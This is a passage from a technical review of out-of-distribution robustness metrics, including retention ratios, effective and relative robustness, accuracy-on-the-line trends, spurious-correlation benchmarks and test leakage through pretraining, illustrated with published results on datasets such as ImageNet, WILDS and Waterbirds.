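The ratio score and the retention ratio have the same numerator. The ratio score divides it by the dataset's ceiling, which is the same for every method, while the retention ratio divides it by the model's own in-distribution (ID) accuracy. A model can therefore raise its retention ratio by becoming worse in-distribution. The two scores are easy to confuse because they are equal for ERM when the ceiling is ERM's own ID accuracy, as it is for several WILDS datasets.

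For methods other than ERM, the retention ratio and the ratio score can differ widely. On RxRx1, ERM has an accuracy of 35.9% on familiar experimental batches and 29.9% on new ones. IRM, which largely failed to learn the task, has 9.9% and 8.2%. Both have a retention ratio of 0.83. If ERM's 35.9% is the ceiling that accuracy on new batches is divided by, the ratio score is 0.83 for ERM and 0.23 for IRM.

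Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two hypothetical models. Model $f_a$ scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while $f_b$ scores 90% and 76%. Taori and colleagues would call $f_a$ more robust because it loses 5 percentage points and $f_b$ loses 14. The retention ratio is also higher for $f_a$, at 0.94 compared with 0.84 for $f_b$. But $f_b$ is more accurate on both test sets, so it would be the better model to use.

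Deliberately damaging a model can even raise its retention ratio. Suppose the task has two equally common classes and $f_b$ replaces half of its answers with coin flips. Its ID accuracy falls to 70% and its OOD accuracy to 63%, but its retention ratio rises from 0.84 to 0.90. A model that only flips coins has a retention ratio of 1. Subtracting chance from both accuracies removes this effect. The coin flips halve both differences, so the ratio is 0.65 before the damage (26/40) and after it (13/20). Another problem remains, which comes from how ID and OOD accuracy vary together among real models.

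### Accuracy on the line

On many datasets, a model's ID accuracy closely predicts its OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. The points often lay close to a straight line, well below the line where the two accuracies are equal. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for.

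| Training data | OOD test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

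Longer training, more training data of the same kind and different settings moved models along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, but not off it. On datasets where such a line holds, a new architecture's higher OOD accuracy may be exactly what its ID accuracy predicts.

The lines are straight only on a transformed scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes could not continue indefinitely. The logit transformation, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, removes this limit by stretching the ends of the scale. Accuracies of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% have logits of about 0, 1, 2 and 3. Miller and colleagues use the similar probit transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

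They also offer a simple theory of why such lines occur. Suppose the examples of two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy of

$$A_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$ and moves the centres a little in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so this movement hardly affects the classifier. What remains is

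$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}),$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The slope depends only on the shift, so linear classifiers lie close to the same line however they were trained, provided that their training gave them no information about the random direction. Pretraining on other data might supply such information, which is one possible reason for pretrained models to lie above the line.

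With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that guesses scores 50% on both test sets, one with 84.1% ID accuracy scores 75.8% after the shift, and one with 97.7% ID accuracy scores 91.9%. Their retention ratios are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.94. These ratios differ even though the shift is the same and none of the three classifiers is unusually robust.

### What a trend does to the ratios

Over a limited range of accuracies, a straight line on ordinary axes is often a good enough approximation. If $A_{\text{OOD}} = a A_{\text{ID}} - b$, then

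$$\frac{A_{\text{OOD}}}{A_{\text{ID}}} = a - \frac{b}{A_{\text{ID}}}.$$

For models on the line, the retention ratio rises with ID accuracy alone when $b$ is positive, falls when $b$ is negative, and stays constant only when $b = 0$.

Suppose that standard models on dataset A of the running example follow $A_{\text{OOD}} = 1.5\,A_{\text{ID}} - 67.5$, and that ERM's ID accuracy is 85%. The line gives ERM's OOD accuracy of 60%, so its retention ratio is 0.71. A larger network with an ID accuracy of 93% would have an OOD accuracy of 72% and a retention ratio of 0.77. The ratio is higher only because the larger network is further along the same line, but a reader could mistake this for an improvement in robustness.

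The ratio score also rises with ID accuracy, because it equals $(a A_{\text{ID}} - b)/C$. With the oracle's 90% as the ceiling, it goes from 0.67 to 0.80. It therefore separates robustness from ID accuracy no better than the retention ratio does. But the ratio score is clearly a measure of OOD accuracy, while the retention ratio appears to correct for a model's ID accuracy because it divides by it.

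### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues subtract the trend instead of dividing by ID accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, takes four steps:

1. Test many standard models, trained without any robustness method, on both the ID and the OOD test set.
2. Convert the accuracies to logits and fit a line with slope $w$ and intercept $c$.
3. Convert the line back to accuracies. For a model with an ID accuracy of $x$, the expected OOD accuracy is $\beta(x) = \text{expit}(w\,\text{logit}(x) + c)$, where expit is the inverse of logit.
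4. Subtract this expected accuracy from the model's actual OOD accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(A_{\text{ID}}(f)).$$

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, whatever its ID accuracy. Suppose a shift halves the odds of a right answer, so that $w = 1$ and $c = -\ln 2$. The model $f_a$ has an ID accuracy of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The trend halves these to 2 to 1, which is an OOD accuracy of 66.7%. Its actual OOD accuracy is 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. For $f_b$, odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Its actual OOD accuracy is 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points. The model $f_a$ would have the higher effective robustness under any trend that rises by more than one point between ID accuracies of 80% and 90%.

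A robustness method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers both accuracies but lowers ID accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. For a model $f$ and a version $f'$ trained with the robustness method, it is

$$\tau(f') = A_{\text{OOD}}(f') - A_{\text{OOD}}(f).$$

Despite its name, this is a difference between two accuracies and not a ratio. Substituting the definition of effective robustness gives

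$$\tau(f') = \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big] + \big[\beta(A_{\text{ID}}(f')) - \beta(A_{\text{ID}}(f))\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in effective robustness, and the second is the change in OOD accuracy that the trend predicts from the change in ID accuracy.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, ranging from artificial corruptions to newly collected photographs, and fitted the trends to 78 standard models. On ImageNetV2, most robustness methods had an effective robustness close to zero. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. One network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 predicted by the trend, so its effective robustness was +1.1. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23.

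Effective and relative robustness disagree most clearly on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a dataset of short runs of nearly identical video frames. ID accuracy is a model's accuracy on one frame from each run, and OOD accuracy is its accuracy on the worst nearby frame. Adversarially trained models, which learn from images with small changes chosen to cause errors, had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, the latter measured on ResNet-50 networks. If the two averages covered the same models and the original networks lay on the trend, lower ID accuracy would have lowered OOD accuracy by about 15 points, more than twice the gain in effective robustness. The adversarially trained models were more consistent from frame to frame than their ID accuracy predicted, but ordinarily trained models still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

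Adversarial training does not always have this drawback. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of +22.7 and a relative robustness of +5.7.

Effective robustness to one kind of shift only weakly predicts effective robustness to another. Among models with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A method that improves results on artificial noise and blur may therefore not improve them on new photographs.

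### Shifts without a stable trend

Measuring effective robustness requires many models and a separate trend for every shift. ImageNet has hundreds of published models, but a new medical dataset may have only five. Some shifts also have no clear trend. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. The spread remained large even when they averaged each model over ten training runs. A line fitted to such points predicts OOD accuracy poorly, so a model's distance from it is a poor measure of robustness. The trend was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, where $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as the theory predicts.

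The relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is not always linear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for more accurate models each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relation between the two accuracies when the data contain a spurious correlation.

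Other datasets have more than one trend. On iWildCam, pretrained models follow a different line from models trained from scratch. A pretrained model can therefore have positive effective robustness if the standard models were trained from scratch, but none if the standard models were also pretrained.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues compared ID and OOD accuracy across 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line for only some pairs. In others, models with almost the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, every model did badly on the OOD data, or there was no visible pattern. The metric can matter as well. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a library for testing models when the link between labels and data sources changes,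 found no strong correlation between ID and OOD worst-group accuracy across five training runs.

### The choice of ID test set

"In-distribution" (ID) has no single meaning when comparing models trained on different data. CLIP-like models learn from captioned web images and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. Several studies used ImageNet as the ID test set and found that these models had exceptionally high effective robustness.

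Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that changing the ID test set can reverse which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models generally lay above the ImageNet models' trend. With an ID test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models' trend. Each group does worse on the ID test set that does not match its training data, which lowers its expected OOD accuracy and so raises its effective robustness.

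Their correction uses one ID test set for each source of training data. If a model's accuracies on the two are $x$ and $y$, its expected OOD accuracy is

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + c\big).$$

This is a plane on logit axes instead of a line. To fit it, Shi and colleagues trained models on each of the two sources and on mixtures of them. The table gives effective robustness in points, averaged over four OOD test sets. LAION is another collection of captioned web images.

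| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only ID test set | Both ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Adding a predictor never lowers $R^2$ on the models used for fitting. But on ImageNet-R, $R^2$ for the 107 models in the LAION comparison rose from 0.216 to 0.982, far more than an uninformative predictor would produce. The correction also worked on models left out of the fit. For published CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30.

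These results show that the CLIP-like models' accuracy on web images predicts their accuracy on sketches and paintings, perhaps because the web images include many of both. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such test sets may not be fully OOD for models with very large training sets. Their method also requires knowledge of each model's training data, so it cannot be used on many commercial models.

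### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy. Teney, Lin and colleagues dispute this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten published networks for Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. A method designed to produce varied classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed this downward trend clearly, along with an upward trend among less accurate models.

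Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such trends because of the models they chose. When they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band like those in the earlier study. They also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, including one of paper abstracts from different years. They do not know how common the pattern is, but their comparison shows that failing to see it in a plot of similarly trained models is weak evidence against it.

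Noisy labels can produce the same pattern. On a version of Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a positive trend with clean labels and a negative trend with noisy labels. Even with noisy labels, the trend stayed positive when training stopped before the models had fitted the noise.

ID and OOD accuracy can also be inversely correlated within part of a dataset whose overall trend is positive. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for groups of examples on which the usual trend breaks down. In some cases, higher ID accuracy went with lower accuracy on more than half of the test set. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the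 worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Such a search will find some groups by chance, so it matters that the examples within each group were also similar in content. A related paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, treats a strong positive trend as a sign of a badly specified benchmark.

Effective robustness has a different interpretation when OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. A method that loses ID accuracy and gains exactly as much OOD accuracy as this trend predicts has an effective robustness of zero. But its relative robustness is positive, and it may be the better choice for the shifted data.

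### Two recent studies

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, shows how much the definition of effective robustness matters. Ponnock calls the retention ratio "effective robustness" but also calculates residuals from a trend. The study trained small image classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes. Some started from a pretrained network's weights, while others started from random weights and learned to copy that network's attention maps, which record how much each part of an image influences the processing of the others.

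Across 15 runs of the copying method, the retention ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978. The correlation between training length and the residual from the trend was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models were used to fit the trend. OOD accuracy improved with longer training, but by less than the trend predicted from the gain in ID accuracy. The models that started from pretrained weights had the higher retention ratio in all three paired comparisons but the lower residual in two of them.

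Ponnock calculated the residuals after seeing the main results, and the 24 models span ID accuracies only from 82.5% to 89.3%, a narrow range for fitting a trend. The main comparisons avoid this problem by using checkpoints with nearly equal ID accuracy. The retention ratio and the residual then rank the models in the same order. At the highest accuracy that both kinds of model reached, their retention ratios differed by no more than 0.005, and the sign of the difference varied.

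Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, measure the gap between the two accuracies in a different way. They trained 40 networks of various sizes to recognise short spoken commands, first on clean recordings and then on recordings with added noise. Their score $F$, which they call fairness, adds the changes in ID and OOD accuracy and averages the sums over the networks. Their score $R$, for robustness, is

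$$R = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\frac{d_i}{d_i'} - 1,$$

where $d_i$ and $d_i'$ are proportional to network $i$'s gap between ID and OOD accuracy after training on clean and on noisy recordings. An $R$ of 1 means that the gaps were on average twice as large with clean training.

Training with vehicle and motor noise improved both scores on test recordings with similar noise, where $F$ was 0.18 and $R$ was 3.05. On Common Voice, a collection from other speakers, $F$ was −0.06 but $R$ was 30.41. The gap had shrunk while overall accuracy fell, so $R$ has the same weakness as the retention ratio. The 30.41 is also hard to interpret because $d_i'$ is in the denominator, so a few networks whose two accuracies happened to be almost equal could account for most of it.

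Reporting $F$ beside $R$ shows the loss of accuracy. When Baranger and Maison combined noisy training with features from HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, $F$ and $R$ were both positive on Common Voice, at 0.08 and 7.97. This is much better evidence of an improvement than the higher $R$ with the negative $F$.

### Which question each measure answers

In the running example, M1 has an ID accuracy of 93% on dataset A, and M2 has 83%. The trend for standard models predicts OOD accuracies of 72% and 57%, but the methods score 75% and 66%.

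| Measure | ERM | M1 | M2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio score | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.73 | How close does the method come to the reference on the shifted data? |
| Retention ratio | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 | What share of its own ID accuracy does the model keep? |
| Effective robustness | 0 | +3 | +9 | How much better is the model than a standard one with the same ID accuracy? |
| Relative robustness | – | +15 | +6 | How much OOD accuracy did the method add to ordinary training? |

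M1 is the better choice for classifying images like those in A, and relative robustness and the ratio score both reflect this. The trend predicts 12 points of its 15-point gain over ERM from its higher ID accuracy. M2 is more interesting to someone looking for ways to make models robust. If its method kept the same nine-point advantage over the trend in a network with M1's ID accuracy, that network would score 81% on the shifted data, six points more than M1.

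## When the dataset does not test the intended robustness

A normalised score measures robustness only to the shift between a dataset's training and test data. Suppose dataset A contains photographs of ten kinds of animal, with cows usually on grass and camels on sand, and the test photographs come from a camera with a different colour balance. The colour change reduces ERM's accuracy to 60%. A method that corrects the colours could match the oracle's 90%, recovering the whole gap for a score of 1, even if it depended on the background as heavily as ERM does, because the cows in the test photographs still stand on grass. The score would correctly describe the method's robustness to the new camera, but it would not show how the method would classify a cow on a beach.

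Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will do well on treated patients and miss the condition in untreated ones. Testing it at another hospital exposes the problem only if tubes and collapsed lungs appear together less often in that hospital's X-rays.

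### When a shift penalises a shortcut

We can work out exactly when this happens in Colored MNIST, where a model that reads every digit correctly scores 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images on average, so ERM does best by following colour. A model that follows colour scores $q$% if colour agrees with the label in $q$% of the test images. The oracle can use either the digit or the colour, whichever predicts the test labels better, and it can predict the opposite of what the colour suggests.

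| Colour agrees with label in test | Follows colour (ERM) | Reads digits | Oracle | Gap between ERM and oracle | Share recovered by reading digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 0 | undefined |
| 80 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 0 | undefined |
| 70 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 0.81 |

Using the colour shortcut lowers test accuracy only when $q$ is below 75. At 80, colour is less reliable than in training, but a model that ignores it still does worse than ERM. At 70, following colour lowers accuracy even though the correlation has not reversed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a general condition of this kind: the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

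*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. When they hold, the upward trend between ID and OOD accuracy disappears. Colored MNIST shows why. Suppose a model follows colour on a share $\lambda$ of the images and reads the digit on the rest. Then

$$A_{\text{ID}} = 75 + 10\lambda, \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = 75 + (q-75)\lambda,$$

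$$\text{so}\quad A_{\text{OOD}} = 75 + \frac{q-75}{10}\,(A_{\text{ID}} - 75).$$

The slope is positive if $q$ is above 75 and negative if it is below. In this family of models, higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy only when relying on the shortcut still raises OOD accuracy.

Real models also differ in how well they recognise digits, and better recognition raises both accuracies. A shortcut can therefore do some harm without making the overall trend negative. The lack of an upward trend does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts either, because the trend also disappears when every model does badly on the test data.

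Whether a test measures robustness depends on the training data as much as the test data. Colored MNIST has three environments, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. DomainBed tests on each in turn after training on the other two, and standard methods do badly only on the 10% environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) found that adding a 70% environment left a large difference between the worst and the typical result, while adding a 20% environment made it much smaller. This is probably because average agreement in training is 80% with the 70% environment but 63% with the 20% one, which is below the 75% accuracy possible from digit shape. By the same reasoning, only one of DomainBed's three original tests penalises relying on colour, because the training data for the other two already include the 10% environment. That test gets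 a third of the weight in an average over all three.

### An audit of common benchmarks

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* also audits leading OOD datasets. Most show accuracy on the line, which the paper takes as a sign that they are misspecified for evaluating robustness to spurious correlations. According to Stanford HAI, the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and the researchers also found that spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments. Only a few datasets pass the audit, and to find more, the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can suddenly break a long-standing association.

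This could explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods on DomainBed. If every correlation in the training data also helps in the test domains, a method that discards some of them loses accuracy. But the same result would occur if the robust methods didn't work, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a benchmark with accuracy on the line.

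Part of a dataset can also fail even when the rest passes. The next table gives the largest group of test examples with a downward trend in each dataset that Salaudeen and colleagues searched. The correlations in these groups are about −0.3 or more negative, across 710 to 4,200 models.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a downward trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
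| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, objects in four styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

They chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations with another, so the trends are not just a product of the search. Difficulty does not explain the trends either, because the examples that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero. In Terra Incognita, the search tended to select partly hidden animals and infrared images and to leave out centred animals in daylight.

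One could calculate normalised scores for such a subset alone, measuring the floor and ceiling on it. But the search selects examples on which the models with the best ID accuracy do badly. If ERM is one of those models, the floor will be unusually low, and almost any different method will appear to recover part of the gap.

Defenders of the existing benchmarks can reply that a natural shift on which ordinary training does best may be the shift a user faces. In the Colored MNIST table, someone whose data have 80% agreement should choose ERM, which beats the digit reader by five points. A benchmark with a reversed correlation would lead that user to choose the wrong model. This is a good reason to say what a dataset is misspecified for, and the paper's claim concerns only robustness to spurious correlations.

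The reply works only if the test data resemble the data in use, and natural data may not. For example, a second hospital's archive of X-rays may also contain many patients with chest tubes. A model that detects tubes could recover the whole gap on that archive and still fail on new, untreated patients. Whether the benchmark is suitable depends on whether doctors will use the model before or after treatment, which cannot be determined from the floor or the ceiling.

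When researchers already suspect a particular shortcut, they can measure reliance on it directly. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) does this for models that answer questions about a text. One of the five shortcuts it covers is assuming that the correct answer shares words with the question. It measures reliance as the smallest relative drop in accuracy on examples where the shortcut does not apply, and compares this with the same models' scores on standard OOD datasets. This method cannot detect a shortcut that nobody has thought of, though a new test set might happen to expose one.

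### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Even benchmarks built to penalise shortcuts can give conflicting results about which methods avoid them. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies and found that results on Waterbirds and NICO++ are negatively correlated across methods. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background usually matches the bird. NICO++ contains photographs of common objects in settings such as grass, water or dim light. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

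Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

1. ERM failure: a model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
2. Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. Convergent validity: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The last criterion requires a measure of similarity. How often the spurious attribute coincides with the label is not enough, because a network that sees only greyscale images cannot exploit colour however well it predicts the label. Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice, once with ERM ($M_{\text{ERM}}$) and once with more weight on examples from small groups ($M_{\text{RW}}$), and compare how well the two predict the labels $Y$ of the worst test group from its inputs $X$:

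$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation makes the task much harder for this network. In a check on Waterbirds, adding noise to the backgrounds made the shortcut less useful and lowered $K$, while adding noise to the birds raised it.

The table gives $K$ and the three criteria for seven of the benchmarks. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in $K$ grows.

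| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM's spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG, objects and backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
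| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three criteria. MultiNLI has clear differences between groups and between methods, but its agreement with other benchmarks does not depend on how similar they are. The boundary between passing and failing is a matter of judgement. Methods are hardly more spread out on MetaShift than on ImageNetBG, yet Bell and colleagues reject only ImageNetBG.

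Some of the disagreement may be noise. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds and the same $K$. On Waterbirds, Group DRO trails both LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, and ReSample, which draws small groups more often. On Citybirds, it leads both. The differences are at most about two points, and each result comes from three training runs. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a more systematic explanation. Simple spurious signals that change strongly, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, favour methods that use group labels or match statistics between domains. The subtler and more complex shifts in DomainBed may not meet the conditions under which those methods work.

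Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its $K$ and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the nearest $K$. They tested this on eight datasets against two simpler rules, which choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over the valid ones (ReSample). Matching by $K$ gave the best or equal best result on five of the eight datasets, but its average score was 71.8, compared with 71.5 for group DRO and 72.3 for ReSample. It averaged less than ReSample because of one bad match. The nearest benchmark to MetaShift was Colored MNIST, whose best method, LISA, scored 72.3 on MetaShift, while ReSample scored 80.0. Matching by $K$ is therefore promising but risky when no benchmark is close. It also requires group labels, and $K$ values from different networks are not comparable.

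### Why normalising does not restore agreement

Normalising for different floors and ceilings does not resolve the disagreement between benchmarks, as Bell and colleagues' results for three methods show. The first table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | Rank | MetaShift | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 87.0 | 1 | 72.3 | 3 |
| ReSample | 85.6 | 2 | 80.0 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 84.8 | 3 | 75.9 | 2 |

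The second gives gap-recovered scores, with chance (50%) as the floor and the best observed accuracy as the ceiling.

| Method | Waterbirds | Rank | MetaShift | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 1.00 | 1 | 0.74 | 3 |
| ReSample | 0.96 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 0.94 | 3 | 0.86 | 2 |

The ranks are the same in both tables, and so is the correlation between the two benchmarks, at −0.61. This holds for any floors and ceilings, provided that each ceiling is above its floor, because a correlation does not change when either variable is shifted or multiplied by a positive number:

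$$\text{corr}(aX+b,\; cY+d) = \text{corr}(X,Y) \quad\text{if } a, c > 0.$$

Normalising can still change which method has the best average, as it did for M1 and M2 in the running example. But someone whose data resemble dataset A should use M1, whichever method has the best average.

### Leakage of test information

A benchmark with a suitable shift can still overstate a method's robustness if the method has had access to information about the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* examines two ways a method can get this information, pretraining and oracle model selection.

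Most DomainBed results come from networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and many test domains contain similar photographs. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer on the training domains worked better than retraining the whole network. We would expect the opposite if a method's accuracy came mainly from the training domains.

| Pretraining of ResNet-50 | Only the last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
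|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images with labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet images without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4 | 57.3 |

With labelled pretraining, the network did better when less of it was retrained on the training domains. The effect was strongest in domains that resemble ImageNet and absent in domains that do not. On the sketches in PACS, for example, retraining the whole network gave 77.1% accuracy, while retraining only the last layer gave 45.9%. The effect may also arise because retraining damages features that were already good, but this too would mean that much of the accuracy came from pretraining.

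The paper then compared ten methods using pretraining without labels and, where possible, two test domains at once. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, stayed first. RSC rose from seventh to second with MoCo-v2, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. Some of these changes in rank reflect small changes in accuracy. Fishr, for example, went from 0.6 points above ERM to 0.3 below it. The comparison with networks that had no pretraining is more informative, because the ranking of methods on those networks correlated more strongly with the rankings under two kinds of unlabelled pretraining (0.576 and 0.600) than with the ranking under labelled pretraining (0.261).

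Oracle model selection had a smaller effect. It raised average accuracy by 0.07 and 0.82 points on two groups of DomainNet domains, and by 0.49 and 1.26 points on two groups from NICO++. When one model had to be selected for three test domains, the largest gain fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points.

Even a gain of this size can change a normalised ranking. In the running example, with ERM as the floor and the oracle as the ceiling, M2 leads M1 by 0.40 to 0.35. If only M1 used oracle model selection and gained 1.26 points on each dataset, its mean would rise to 0.41. The ceiling would not change, because the oracle already learns from labelled test-distribution data. Pretraining can raise the ceiling as well as a method's score if the oracle starts from the same network, but it usually raises the ceiling by less because the oracle has less left to learn.

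### Models pretrained on web-scale data

Leakage through pretraining is harder to avoid with models like CLIP, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 8–14% of the images in one such collection were renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images but left millions of other renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead used a classifier to select 57 million natural images, trained a CLIP model on them from scratch, and compared it with one trained on 57 million random images from the same collection.

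| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random selection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in training, CLIP kept less than half its accuracy on renditions and lost none on natural images. The ratio between the first two models was similar with 4 million training images, so the result probably also applies to larger collections. If ImageNet-trained ERM is the floor and a model trained on renditions is the ceiling, an ordinary CLIP model scores high partly because it has also seen renditions in training.

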